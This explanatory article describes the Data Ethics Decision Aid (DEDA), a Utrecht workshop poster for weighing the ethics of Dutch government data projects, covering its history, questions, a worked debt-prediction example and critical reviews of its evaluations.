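# The Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA) in Dutch government

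## Why was DEDA made, and which Dutch public bodies took it up?

The Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA; in Dutch, De Ethische Data Assistent) is a method for discussing the ethical problems of a data project, meaning any plan by an organisation to collect, combine or analyse data, with or without an algorithm or AI. It consists of a large poster with questions, a handbook that explains them, and a workshop in which a moderator leads a group of civil servants through the poster. The Utrecht Data School, a research and teaching group at Utrecht University now called Data School, began developing it with the City of Utrecht in 2016. Data School's *Data Ethics Decision Aid Handbook* (2026), written for the current version, 4.0, credits the concept to Mirko Tobias Schäfer and Aline Franzke. Iris Muis, the school's team manager, is among the later editors and has led many of the workshops.

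*Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA)*, a peer-reviewed journal article by Franzke, Muis and Schäfer (2021), gives the fullest account of why and how they made the tool. They are describing their own product, which matters more for the later claims about uptake than for the history.

### Welfare tasks, data and SyRI

In 2014 and 2015 the Dutch national government handed most social welfare tasks to the municipalities, including youth services, care for chronically ill and elderly residents, and help for the unemployed. It gave them no more resources to do the work, according to Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022) in *Public Values and Technological Change*, a chapter that Schäfer and Muis also co-authored. Many municipalities hoped that data analysis would make up for the shortfall by showing who was eligible for support, or where an early visit from a social worker might prevent larger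 costs later. Other projects had little to do with welfare. Zaanstad built a monitor to predict rot in the foundations of buildings, Dordrecht built a model to predict which pupils would leave school early, and The Hague, Leiden and Utrecht scanned number plates to manage parking. A few cities did most of the experimenting, and officials did not share the results nationally.

Some government data projects went wrong publicly. When the school launched DEDA, Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School develops Data Ethics Decision Aid* reported that tax service analysts had worked with data on 11 million taxpayers while nobody monitored access, and that cities had let companies track people through town by their phones' wifi signals. Franzke and colleagues recount that Amsterdam committed a privacy breach by analysing the Facebook data of teenagers who loitered in public spaces.

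The largest controversy concerned SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a national system for detecting benefit, allowance and tax fraud. The Minister of Social Affairs and Employment ran it at the request of public bodies, including municipalities. It linked these bodies' files and gave people points for each risk indicator they matched. If someone scored above a fixed threshold, analysts at the ministry's inspectorate examined the case. The outcome was a "risk report", a finding that the person deserved investigation. People learned of a report about them only if they asked.

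On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court struck down the SyRI legislation for violating the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The judges accepted that welfare fraud was serious enough to justify a measure of this kind and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves, but they objected that no outsider could check the indicators, the model or its validation. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and without such a check the court could not rule out that the system tied low income or a migration background to fraud. The court also found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible" for processing.

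The SyRI ruling came more than three years after the first version of DEDA, so it cannot have been a reason for making the tool, although it may well have increased demand afterwards. SyRI is also not a clear example of a project that is lawful but still objectionable, because it turned out to be unlawful. Parliament had given it an explicit basis in statute from January 2014, with retention periods and duties of confidentiality, so a municipal official who requested a SyRI project in 2016 was following the statute.

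The gap between law and ethics is easier to see in routine cases. Siffels and colleagues describe a session in September 2018 at a large government organisation that wanted to modernise its website. The team could show every visitor the same page or tailor it to each citizen, and at first nobody thought the choice controversial. Then the participants noticed that tailored pages would end equal access to government information, and that somebody would have to decide what each citizen did not see. They concluded that they had no mandate to make that choice and that politicians should make it. Franzke and colleagues give three more general reasons why complying with the law does not settle such matters: law lags behind technology, it leaves many choices to administrators' discretion, and municipal councils bring different values into policy.

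In April 2017, Taylor, Leenes and van Schendel, who had no stake in DEDA, reached a similar diagnosis in *Public Sector Data Ethics*, a report for the Ministry of the Interior. They found a gap in the oversight of government data use. Public bodies checked whether they spent money efficiently and complied with data protection law, but dealt with ethics case by case, after a problem had arisen. Rather than a workshop, they proposed central principles applied sector by sector, bodies that could oversee and enforce them, and some form of reporting to the public. The report therefore supports the view that oversight was lacking, but it does not show that a discussion among colleagues, without an overseer, would provide it.

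### What a DPIA covers

European law does require one assessment in advance. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), the joint guidance of the EU's privacy regulators, set out the minimum content:

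- a description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes
- an assessment of the risks to the people whose data it concerns
- the measures that will address those risks

Organisations typically need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as medical or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. An organisation that skips a required DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million or, for a company, 2% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

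Franzke and colleagues somewhat overstate the case when they argue that a DPIA "does not inquire into values carried or transformed by a data project". According to the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, the rights at stake are primarily privacy and data protection but can include others, such as freedom from discrimination, so a thorough DPIA on a fraud model should cover bias. But some data projects don't need a DPIA because they use no personal data, and many that do use it stay below the high-risk threshold. A DPIA also has no obvious place for asking whether a project fits the organisation's aims, or whether the civil servants designing it are making a decision that belongs to the council.

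Data School presents DEDA and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) as complements. If a DEDA session reveals a high privacy risk, the organisation must still complete a DPIA, and notes from the session can help with it. The legal duty to do so took effect on 25 May 2018, after DEDA's first version. Practice still lagged in April 2019, when participants at one large municipality told Siffels and colleagues that their data protection officer, who independently checks compliance with privacy law, had approved only one project through a DPIA. In the SyRI case, the State had done one DPIA for the legislation as a whole and none for the separate projects, and The Hague District Court found that the State had not explained its defence of that choice.

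### From a list of values to a poster on the table

Work on DEDA began in December 2015 and January 2016, when the researchers interviewed eight people about data work at the City of Utrecht, including a privacy officer, a security officer, the open data coordinator and an analyst whose company sold datasets to municipalities. Each interview took about 50 minutes and followed ten questions about the person's role, their daily work, the ethical difficulties they met and what they would expect from an ethics tool. The security officer complained of having far more information than the City could use: "We have to ask the right questions to get the right answers." Several respondents said that a dialogue-based tool would help them.

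The developers thought the first prototype looked too much like a generic list of values and rules and offered little guidance to someone reviewing a particular project. They took it back to the same group of civil servants for an hour, revised it, and met the group again. The second version had modules, so a team could pick out informed consent, bias or privacy. It also included "exit strategies" for changing a project's design or dropping the project, but it still lacked a dialogue.

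The third version of DEDA was a poster for a group to use around a table. Users had asked for fewer questions and an easier procedure, and one objected that "too much work needs to be done individually". The developers responded with a layout meant to keep the group talking, with room to record the deliberation on the poster or a separate sheet. They also noticed how much depended on the moderator, who could explain a question when participants did not see its point, and they wrote a manual with background and examples. According to Siffels and colleagues, a group of applied ethics students, whom the 2021 article does not mention, also worked on the first version, alongside the City's analysts, project managers, policy advisers and data protection officer.

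In November 2016, Utrecht Data School presented what it called the first stable version, DEDA 1.0, to ten researchers experienced in data ethics, including two professors, an ethicist from the Rathenau Institute, several doctoral students and a member of a university's ethical assessment committee. They worked with the poster and liked it, and the session led to no further changes. The first DEDA handbook, the school's *De Ethische Data Assistent*, followed in March 2017. The City of Utrecht had commissioned it, and its subtitle refers only to municipal data projects, whereas the 2026 edition refers to governmental ones.

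However, the test with researchers had not revealed a problem with step 3 of the poster. This step summarised several ethical theories, such as utilitarianism (judging an action by its consequences for everybody's wellbeing) and virtue ethics (considering what a person of good character would do). Participants were meant to apply each theory to their project, see that the verdicts could differ, and reach a better-informed decision. The ten researchers did this easily, but civil servants found it too complex and at times confusing, since few of them had any training in philosophy. It probably also failed because a team that has spent three hours finding problems in its project wants to know what to do about them, and rival theories give it several answers with no way to choose.

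In version 2.0, the developers replaced the step with a review of the project and the decisions participants had just made. Participants compared these with their organisation's explicit values and its place in society. A short description of ethical concepts stayed on the poster to help them think.

The change fits the two theories that Franzke and colleagues say they drew on. According to value-sensitive design, technology always has values built into it, so designers should deal with those values openly throughout the design process. According to ethical pluralism, which Franzke and colleagues take from the philosopher Charles Ess, people who disagree about a norm such as privacy are often interpreting or applying a shared norm in different ways. On that view, a tool can have an organisation state its own values and check the project against them, without choosing between Kant and the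 utilitarians. The developers concede that this makes results less consistent, since two teams in two cities may settle the same case differently.

### Trying it, using it, requiring it

DEDA spread first through the municipalities' own networks. The school gave data ethics workshops at the 2016 and 2018 conferences of the four largest cities' chief information officers, and the annual congress of the VNG, the Association of Netherlands Municipalities, also included workshops in 2017 and 2019. The VNG later offered DEDA workshops in its programme for data-driven management. By 2022, as Siffels and colleagues report, it had made DEDA part of a regular "Data Awareness Day" for municipalities and hired a DEDA adviser, and a consultancy, Verdonck Kloosters & Associates, held a licence to carry out assessments with it. National users included the Ministry of General Affairs (the prime minister's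 department) and the Directorate-General for Public Works and Water Management. Companies including Schiphol, Rabobank and the telecoms firm KPN also tried it.

The developers have published three totals, each measuring something different. Franzke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that over 30 Dutch government organisations were using the framework. A year later, Siffels and colleagues wrote that the school had held workshops with more than sixty organisations, including a few companies. According to an undated Utrecht University interview, *We want to take part in shaping the digital society*, Muis has given at least two hundred workshops and lectures in more than 50 municipalities. That would be roughly one in eight of the 388 municipalities in 2017. These totals can't be compared to show growth, since a lecture is not a review of a project and a workshop in 2018 is not evidence of use in 2022.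 The school also charges for its workshops and uses the proceeds to fund research, so the organisations it counts are its own customers.

Most named users of DEDA are recorded as using it only once. On 2 June 2020, two groups at the City of Groningen used it to discuss new software for social services. Gemeente Groningen's *Verslag sessie met De Ethische Data Assistent (DEDA)* (2020), the report of that session, notes that one group needed extra time because not everybody was clear about what the project was. More recently, Wetterskip Fryslân, the water authority of Friesland, used DEDA to discuss its plan to inspect the flood defences on the island of Schiermonnikoog by drone. According to Digital Government's *Practical insights from using the ethical tool DEDA* (2026), it brought together a drone pilot, lawyers, analysts, privacy officers and communications advisers for one session, and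 evaluated the result six months later. It is unclear from these accounts whether either organisation used DEDA again for its next project.

Regular use is harder to document. The VNG's adviser and the consultancy's licence suggest regular use, because neither makes much sense for an occasional workshop. The evidence from Zaanstad is stronger. Since September 2017 the municipality has held ethical reviews of data projects that make predictions, and a senior adviser there sent the developers a photograph of the DEDA poster on the wall of the data analysts' office. The photograph is still thin evidence, because it does not establish that the analysts follow the poster in each review.

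A requirement to hold an ethical review is not necessarily a requirement to use DEDA. Utrecht made ethical reviews mandatory in 2018. Franzke and colleagues trace the rule to *Utrecht ruimte voor iedereen* (2018), the coalition agreement of the governing parties GroenLinks, D66 and ChristenUnie Utrecht. They also write that some organisations, which they do not name, have made DEDA an obligatory step in designing sensitive data projects. Siffels and colleagues describe a big municipality, also unnamed, whose council ordered an ethical assessment of every data project. The municipality then booked DEDA workshops for several of these projects.

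Utrecht has kept up the policy. The City has an ethics team, "Uthiek", and has had the team's mandate, methods and a sample of its ethical impact assessments reviewed. In December 2025, the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Utrecht, reported in *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* that the City wants an ethical test of every algorithm before use. But it also found that departments apply the City's internal guidelines for algorithms inconsistently, and that the City keeps poor track of the improvements called for in these tests.

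Outside the Netherlands, there are more translations and recommendations of DEDA than documented projects using it. The Finnish government had it translated, and the poster also exists in English, German, Swedish and Greek. According to Utrecht University, academics in Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Germany and Greece work with the school's tools. A draft of the US Federal Data Strategy's ethics framework listed DEDA as a resource in 2020, and an EU-funded research project recommended it for writing codes of conduct on digital citizenship. The developers said in 2021 that they had not yet introduced it systematically outside the Netherlands. When they showed it to German officials, most thought the Dutch examples of data use sounded like "science fiction".

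Nobody knows how many organisations have used DEDA or how many sessions they have run. Anyone can download the poster and handbook for free and run a session without telling Utrecht Data School, and Franzke and colleagues admit that they can hardly trace who does so or how. The published figures therefore leave out sessions that organisations ran on their own, and they include organisations that may have tried DEDA only once.

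## What happens in a DEDA workshop, and what are participants asked?

To hold a DEDA session, an organisation needs the poster, sticky notes, half a day and a project to discuss. In the handbook for version 4.0 (February 2026), Data School accepts any project that comes from the organisation itself, involves data and could go wrong ethically. But Franzke and colleagues want the project to be in development or redevelopment, because a team can only act on what it discovers while it can still change the design.

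Four to eight people sit around each poster for three to four hours. Muis told Utrecht University that DEDA is best compared to the Game of the Goose, a board game played along a spiral track. Participants should come from different professions, since no single official can answer all the questions. An analyst may know where a dataset came from, but a social worker has a better idea of how residents will react when the municipality uses it to contact them. One group that Franzke and colleagues photographed consisted of data analysts, a data protection officer, a policy adviser, a domain expert, a project manager and an alderwoman (a member of the municipal executive). Data School's workshops take up to 25 people, so they need several posters, and the groups present their findings to each other at the end.

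The organiser first summarises the project. Before any discussion, each participant writes down one or two personal values and one or two values of the organisation, each on its own sticky note, and puts them on the table. The notes are there to remind people during the session of what they care about. Writing alone probably also helps those who disagree with their colleagues. In the 2022 handbook, Data School warned that people with a bad feeling about a project tend to keep quiet when the rest of the group favours it.

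After that, the group works through the questions in order while someone writes down the answers. If nobody knows an answer, finding it becomes an action point. A group may skip a cluster that doesn't apply, but Data School advises going back to skipped technical questions in a later phase of the project.

### The 49 questions

Data School's October 2025 poster starts with six introductory questions. The group explains why the project is needed, what it involves, what its goal is, what the organisation will do with the results, whom the project affects and what problems participants already see. The question about results is easy to underestimate, because a team can have a detailed plan for a model and only a vague idea of what happens after it produces a list of names.

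The technical part has 22 questions in five clusters. In the data sources cluster, participants list every dataset and where it came from, and consider which groups are missing from the data. Data School gives the example of a traffic plan that relies on smartphone data and so leaves out many elderly people. Another risk is a proxy, which is a characteristic that looks neutral but reveals a protected one. For example, low literacy can reveal a person's origin. If the group gets stuck on bias, the moderator should stop that discussion, because bias has its own cluster later.

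The algorithms cluster is the longest, with nine questions. In question 14, the group has to explain why the project needs this algorithm and whether anyone considered other options. Siffels and colleagues describe a workshop in December 2018 at which nobody from a large municipality could explain why its project needed certain techniques, except that an external party had recommended them. Question 17 is about human oversight, particularly how much freedom an employee has to depart from the algorithm's output. An official who formally makes the decision may still approve whatever appears on the screen. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a system's answer too easily automation bias.

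Three short clusters follow:

- **Anonymization.** How has the team checked that nobody can trace the data back to a person? Deleting names and social security numbers is often not enough, because someone can combine postcode, age and gender with another dataset and identify people anyway.
- **Visualization.** What would be another way to show the results? Readers of a map in red and green will see good and bad neighbourhoods where a table would have given them only numbers.
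- **Access and reuse.** Which outside parties can get at the data or the results, and are these suitable for reuse? Data that a municipality collected for one purpose may be misleading for another, and the GDPR restricts such reuse.

The 21 societal questions begin with privacy. The group has to name the relevant laws and say whether there has been a DPIA and whether the data protection officer is involved. At the same workshop in December 2018, the data protection officer heard about the project for the first time. He told Siffels and colleagues afterwards that he would never approve it.

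The bias cluster starts with participants' gut feelings. Data School argues that unease is useful even if unfounded, because outsiders may well react to the algorithm the same way. The group then looks for possible discrimination and for feedback loops, in which a project's results become its new data. For example, if police patrol a neighbourhood more because they have found more crime there, they will find still more, and the figures will seem to justify the extra patrols.

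Under transparent communication, participants say whether the project could cause public outrage and why, and whether the people it affects can object or opt out. A team that does not want to publicise its project has to explain why. The organization cluster covers gaps in responsibility, which were common in the workshops that Siffels and colleagues observed. In several workshops, participants doubted that the responsible alderman or alderwoman knew enough about the project. Participants also answer a question about employees' own work, since people who leave a specialised task to software may lose the skill to do it or to notice when the software is wrong.

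The last cluster, future scenarios, includes function creep, which is when data is used for something other than its original purpose. Data School's example is an office that introduces entry passes for security and later uses the records to monitor individual employees. The cluster also covers dependence on suppliers, the climate, long-term effects, and how and when the organisation will judge the project.

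Participants then return to the values on their sticky notes and say in turn whether the project reflects them. A missing value may be irrelevant, as loyalty is to an anonymous count of passers-by. If it is relevant, the group discusses what to change in the project. According to the handbook, participants should stick each value where the project reflects it most positively, but according to the poster they should look for both positive and negative effects. The poster's version seems better, because a group that looks only for positive effects will miss conflicts between the project and its values.

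Participants answer four questions at the end of the session. Under what conditions can the project proceed or not proceed, given the action points? How well does it protect the values of the organisation and the participants? What are the main ethical issues? What new or unexpected insights came up? In the values question on the Dutch poster, Utrecht Data School also asks whether protecting those values requires extra action. The question about conditions is the most important, because it allows an answer between yes and no. But the people at the table often can't stop a project, so their conditions apply only if whoever is responsible for it accepts them.

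### A model that predicts debt

In October 2018, Siffels and colleagues moderated a DEDA workshop for a small municipality where a relatively large share of residents struggled with debt. The municipality wanted to use an algorithm to identify people at high risk of financial trouble and offer them help before they went bankrupt. The participants agreed at the start that the goal was residents' wellbeing, and during the three-hour workshop they kept returning to how a resident would experience the offer. They realised that an official who turns up unannounced to help can seem patronising and invasive. One participant said that staff should come without labels or judgement and make an offer that people were free to refuse.

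That group used an earlier version of DEDA. The questions in version 4.0 would raise further problems with the same plan. Question 14, on alternatives, might lead the group to compare the model with a debt advice desk advertised to everyone. Question 11, on who is missing from the data, matters because a model trained on the municipality's existing debt cases will have little data about people who borrow from relatives and never ask for help.

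Question 20 is about the errors the algorithm makes and how the organisation handles them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the municipality has 10,000 residents, of whom 500 will fall into debt. The model flags 800 people and is right about 300 of them.

| | Will fall into debt | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,000 | 9,200 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

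Data School explains three measures for such a model in the handbook. Precision is the share of flagged people who will fall into debt (300 / 800, or 37.5%). Recall is the share of people heading for debt that the model flags (300 / 500, or 60%). The handbook gives the right formula for recall but describes recall as "the actual number of positive cases", which here would be 500. Accuracy is the share of all residents that the model classifies correctly ((300 + 9,000) / 10,000, or 93%).

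Accuracy is a poor measure when the thing to be predicted is rare. A supplier could truthfully advertise this model as 93% accurate, but a model that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate. It would be right about the 9,500 people who stay out of debt and would help no one. Still, using this model, the municipality would reach 300 of the 500 residents who need help, compared with only about 40 if it picked 800 residents at random.

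The group would then have to decide whether it is acceptable to approach 500 people needlessly to reach 300 who need help. That depends on the answer to question 4, what the municipality will do with the results. A friendly letter to someone without money problems does little harm, but an unannounced visit might do more. The municipality could also flag fewer people by setting a higher threshold, which would usually reduce needless offers but would miss more than the current 200 people heading for debt. No formula can settle how many needless visits one prevented bankruptcy is worth, so choosing the threshold is a political decision, even if it looks like a technical setting.

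The group would also need to know who the 500 are. If most of them live in one neighbourhood or have a migration background, the municipality is treating some residents as likely debtors much more often than others, and often wrongly. The handbook recommends statistical tests for such differences. However, these tests only work if the municipality knows which group each resident belongs to, and it may not have that information or be allowed to use it.

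Other questions would also affect the design. Residents can't object to a prediction they don't know about (question 38). Fraud investigators might find a list of people with likely money problems useful, so the group would have to settle in advance who may see it (question 44). Success is hard to measure (question 48) because someone who accepts help and stays out of debt looks the same in the records as someone the model flagged by mistake, so effective help makes the model seem less accurate. To tell the two cases apart, the municipality would need to compare flagged residents who received an offer with similar residents who did not, which means withholding help from some people for a time.

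At the end, a group might agree to proceed only if staff write before they visit and nobody outside the debt team sees the list. It might instead decide that the advice desk would be enough without a model. Siffels and colleagues don't report what the real municipality decided.

### Open questions, a spiral and a moderator

When Utrecht Data School tested the poster with researchers in 2016, one of them feared that ethics would become just another impact assessment and give people no reason to reflect. Franzke and colleagues therefore insist that DEDA is not a checklist and that each question needs a full answer, not a yes or a no. But a group can still answer "yes" to the questions about whether there has been a DPIA and whether the data protection officer is involved, and move on. Some participants told Siffels and colleagues in October 2018 that they would have preferred a checklist. The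 Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, has also raised concerns about DEDA's questions. Franzke and colleagues mention the criticism without explaining it, and reply that in their experience open questions are a good way to start a discussion.

The poster's text runs in a spiral, so nobody can read all of it from one seat and participants have to read questions aloud to each other. The developers hoped that this would weaken hierarchies, for example between managers and their staff or between men and women. Their impression from moderating workshops is that it has helped people speak up, but they haven't tested the spiral against an ordinary list.

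Franzke and colleagues require a moderator for an organisation's first session and offer training for employees who want to lead later ones. They found that most civil servants don't read background material closely and want someone to take them through the process. Without a moderator, a group can also avoid every difficult question by turning it into an action point. Franzke and colleagues can't enforce the requirement, however, because anyone can download the poster.

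The moderator's role is not entirely neutral. Siffels and colleagues write that moderators only facilitate and do not tell participants what to decide, but also that the school's moderators give expert opinions and help participants recognise ethical issues. This makes a session more useful, but it also means that a group with an experienced moderator from Utrecht may find problems it would miss if a colleague moderated.

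The written record is meant to make the organisation accountable. It preserves the group's decisions and reasons, including its reasons for not doing something, and can be the basis for a report on the project. Franzke and colleagues suggest that journalists, council members or citizens could request it. But they would first have to know that the session took place, and neither the poster nor the handbook requires the organisation to publish anything.

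The organisations that came to Utrecht Data School had often looked at two other tools first. One was Tada, a set of principles that the Amsterdam Economic Board and its partners drafted in 2017. More than a thousand people and organisations have signed it, according to the Board's *Manifesto Tada*. The principles in *Tada data manifest*, published by Waag, one of the institutions that initiated Tada, include being "open and transparent" and holding data from the city in common. Franzke and colleagues object that such principles are too abstract to guide a particular project, and cite a similar criticism of Tada by Merel Noorman and Linnet Taylor. In the debt case, a commitment to openness would not help officials decide whether to write or to visit.

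But Franzke and colleagues don't mention one advantage of principles. A citizen can hold Amsterdam to a published promise, whereas a DEDA group chooses its own values and could choose undemanding ones. DEDA contains norms too. In a 2019 comparison of ways to make algorithms accountable, Buhmann, Paßmann and Fieseler called its questions "implicitly normative". The question on climate, for instance, makes sense only if a data project ought to consider the climate.

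The other tool was the Data Ethics Canvas of the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit organisation. It is much closer to DEDA, since it is also a poster with questions, such as who could be negatively affected by the project (ODI's *The Data Ethics Canvas*). In the published comparison of the three tools, Franzke and colleagues, who made DEDA, argue that it goes further than the canvas because it starts from the organisation's values, separates questions about data from questions about responsibility, and has a workshop designed to get departments talking to each other. They used an earlier version of the canvas, which had fourteen areas. The current version groups its prompts into four colour-coded categories, as ODI's *Refining the Data Ethics Canvas* explains, and ODI's *Data Ethics Canvas* describes a user guide, slides and a template for a workshop, so the difference is probably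 smaller than they suggest.

### What is new in version 4.0

Version 2.0, in use in 2020, had 46 questions, and version 3.1, from 2022, already had 49. Earlier posters included some of the subjects that look like a response to recent debates about AI.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Will a person evaluate the results before use? | Can people correct the algorithm's mistakes and deviate from it? | How much can people deviate, and what skills do they need to oversee it? |
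| Staff skills | Can someone on the team explain the algorithm? | Can someone on the team explain the algorithm? | Do employees have the necessary skills, and how will they get training? |
| Data sovereignty | No question | No question | How does the project pursue independence? |
| Climate | No question | No question | Does the project help or undermine climate goals? |
| Evaluation | No question | When will the project be evaluated? | When will it be evaluated, and how will success be measured? |

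Human oversight is not a new topic in DEDA, but the question about the overseer's skills is new. It is a sensible addition, because people can make little use of the right to overrule an algorithm if they can't tell when it is wrong. The question about evaluation had been added by version 3.1. It fills a gap that van Wijk identified in *Gezocht* (2019), a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Van Wijk also found that DEDA did not directly address the operational side of projects. The new questions on training and on how a project changes employees' work partly address this.

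Data sovereignty and climate are the two entirely new subjects. Data School defines sovereignty as control over data: where they are stored, which laws apply, who can process them, and whether the organisation depends on one supplier. A project team should be able to answer most of these questions. The climate question is harder because few teams will know how much energy their supplier's data centre uses, and it may often end as an action point. The algorithms cluster also became more demanding. Groups now have to justify their choice of algorithm and say how they measure its performance, and the handbook has a technical explanation of error measures in place of the 2022 edition's chapter on moral theories.

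To make room, the developers dropped some questions. In version 3.1, participants had to say what the organisation would tell the public if something failed, and who would prepare that message. The 2025 poster has only a general question about communication. The 2022 poster by Franzke and colleagues also ended by instructing participants to write down who would carry out each action point. In version 4.0 the group reviews the action points but no longer has to record who will carry them out, so a moderator who wants someone to follow them up has to ask for names.

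## What do the evaluations show?

Researchers published four studies of DEDA between 2019 and 2022, and its developers wrote or co-wrote three of them. Franzke and colleagues surveyed workshop participants. Utrecht Data School worked with the VNG to follow data projects in several municipalities for *Op weg naar een datagedreven gemeente* (2021) ("Towards a data-driven municipality"). Siffels and colleagues analysed their own field notes. Van Wijk interviewed people at three organisations for a master's thesis. There seems to be no independent evaluation from 2023 to 2026, and none of the four studies covers version 4.0.

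The developers moderated the workshops they studied, and the school charges for those workshops. Siffels and colleagues disclose this. Franzke and colleagues declare no conflict of interest, but they list their double role as developers and moderators as a limitation.

Van Wijk was only partly an outsider, though Utrecht Data School presents him as one. He had no part in making DEDA and studied in Rotterdam. But he chose his cases in consultation with the school, and only from organisations where the school had run the workshop. His first reader was A.J. Meijer, presumably the same Meijer who wrote a 2019 framework for local government with Schäfer. None of this makes his findings wrong, but an organisation where the workshop had gone poorly was probably less likely to be included in the thesis.

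The four studies also overlap, so they offer less separate evidence than their number suggests. The survey covers 12 workshops from 2018 and early 2019, and most of the field notes that Siffels and colleagues cite date from the same period. One of van Wijk's cases, a ministry's plan to personalise a government website, is very probably the September 2018 session that Siffels and colleagues describe, and another closely resembles their debt case.

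### Did participants learn anything?

Franzke and colleagues collected 136 questionnaires (their introduction gives 137). Participants rated the same five statements before and after the workshop, on a five-point scale from "I totally agree" to "I totally disagree". The statements follow five levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that runs from remembering facts to evaluating them. The first was "I know the benefits and pitfalls of data projects", and the fifth was about having an informed opinion and being able to advise others. Scores rose on all five statements, with the largest increases on the first and fifth, and among people who had rated their knowledge low.

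It is impossible to tell how much they rose. Franzke and colleagues print no averages, no effect size and no significance test, so the gain could be a tenth of a point or two points. The one statistic they give is Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.787:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of statements (five), $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to statement *i*, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the participants' total scores. Alpha is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others too. If the answers to each statement vary equally, an alpha of 0.787 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.42 between pairs of statements.

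That alpha is respectable for a short questionnaire, but it doesn't measure learning. If every participant had scored one point higher after the workshop, or every participant one point lower, the variances, and therefore alpha, would have been the same.

The survey had no control group, so several things other than DEDA could have raised the scores. Each workshop began with a presentation about data projects and ethics, which might have been enough to teach people the benefits and pitfalls. Participants filled in the second form right after spending three or four hours with the people who had made the tool, which may also have raised their scores. People with low initial scores gained more, but this would be expected even without any learning, because those who ticked the top answer at the start couldn't go up, and unusually low first answers tend to be higher the second time.

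Franzke and colleagues concede that participants were judging their own knowledge. An official who discovers during a session how much the team has overlooked might also reasonably feel less competent afterwards, which would count as a failure in the survey. Nobody surveyed the participants again months later. They probably left the workshops feeling more confident about data ethics, but the survey can't establish that they knew more or that their projects improved.

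### What happened to the projects

Van Wijk asked about the projects themselves, interviewing three people at the municipality of Woudenberg, one at the Ministry of General Affairs and four at Nictiz, the Dutch expertise centre for digital health care. He judged DEDA's contribution on ten indicators of responsible data use, most of them from the 2017 report by Taylor, Leenes and van Schendel. His verdicts for Woudenberg and the ministry were identical.

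| What a responsible organisation does | DEDA's contribution |
|---|---|
| Thinks through the ethics of its data, its algorithms and its working practice (3 indicators) | Direct |
| Defines what it will do, and can explain and justify it (2) | Indirect |
| Does what it defined, monitors itself and intervenes when practice departs from the norm (3) | None |
| Arranges oversight and evaluates regularly (2) | None |

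So DEDA helped with planning a project but not with running it. This is believable, because van Wijk found that the poster used at the time had gaps on evaluation and operations. He recommended filling these gaps, promoting DEDA more clearly as a tool for the start of a project, and giving organisations material for moderating their own sessions.

The municipality of Woudenberg wanted to identify residents with problematic debts early. After the DEDA workshop, the team decided to start with a pilot that would use only payment arrears at the housing association and health insurers. Residents could refuse help, and the team would evaluate the results after six months. Respondents valued the mix of participants most, and one had met partners from social services with whom they normally never dealt. The municipality's information security officer joined the project only after the workshop, because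 nobody there could answer the security questions. This officer gave Van Wijk the strongest endorsement, wanting to make DEDA or something like it compulsory. Van Wijk's selection criteria required interviewees to have attended the workshop, but the officer apparently had not.

The ministry was considering tracking cookies for Rijksoverheid.nl, the central government website, which had 37.9 million unique visitors in 2017. The software would compare a visitor's clicks with those of earlier visitors, assign the visitor to a category and show a matching home page on the next visit. Siffels and colleagues report that the participants concluded they had no mandate to decide this. Van Wijk's interviewee remembered that some participants would accept the plan with good safeguards, while others thought the government should not do it at all. Both accounts may be true, because a divided group has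 a good reason to refer a decision to a higher level, but van Wijk had only one interview and could not check.

The session at Nictiz went less smoothly. Some of the group did not know the case well, and one respondent complained that the first two points could take two hours. Respondents also regretted that patients were absent. Patients increasingly help design new health care services, but a DEDA group usually has to imagine what the people affected would think.

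Van Wijk had no measurements from before the sessions, so he asked respondents to compare their project with similar ones that had not used DEDA. His evidence for DEDA's effect is therefore what eight people remembered and believed.

Some of the benefit may come simply from getting people into one room. The data protection officer who learned of a project only at the workshop in December 2018 could have raised his objection by phone, but nobody had called him. Such late discoveries can waste years of work. An official at another municipality told Utrecht Data School that a refusal by the privacy officer would end a project that had already taken two years.

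### Compulsory sessions and ethics washing

Siffels and colleagues used the workshops to study how public bodies handle data, not to evaluate DEDA. They analysed notes from eleven of the more than sixty organisations they had visited. At least two researchers attended each workshop, and more than one person coded the notes, but they do not explain in the chapter how they chose the eleven. The chapter nevertheless contains the most critical observations about DEDA in any of the four studies. These observations deserve some trust because they went against the researchers' financial interests.

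The quality of the discussion depended heavily on who took part. At one large municipality in October 2018, participants struggled because they did not understand the difference between anonymised data and pseudonymised data, which someone with the key can still trace back to a person. Employees of commercial companies had more trouble with the ethical questions than civil servants did. In early 2018, one company employee suggested pretending, for the sake of efficiency, that the clients didn't matter.

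The more serious problem was participants who did not want to be there. After a city council ordered an ethical assessment of every data project, project managers at workshops in January and February 2019 called the session a *moetje*, a "have-to". In another workshop, some participants believed that answering the questions on the poster would make their project ethically sound. Moderators found it hard to get reluctant groups to discuss whether the project should go ahead at all. By the time of the workshops, it was often too late to change the design, so some participants proposed calling their project a pilot, and some wanted to break the ethical rules to find out where the limits were.

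Woudenberg also turned its project into a pilot, and van Wijk counted that in DEDA's favour. Woudenberg, however, set a date for the evaluation, planned to use less data and accepted that the project might have to stop. Without any of these changes, calling a project a pilot only makes it easier to defend.

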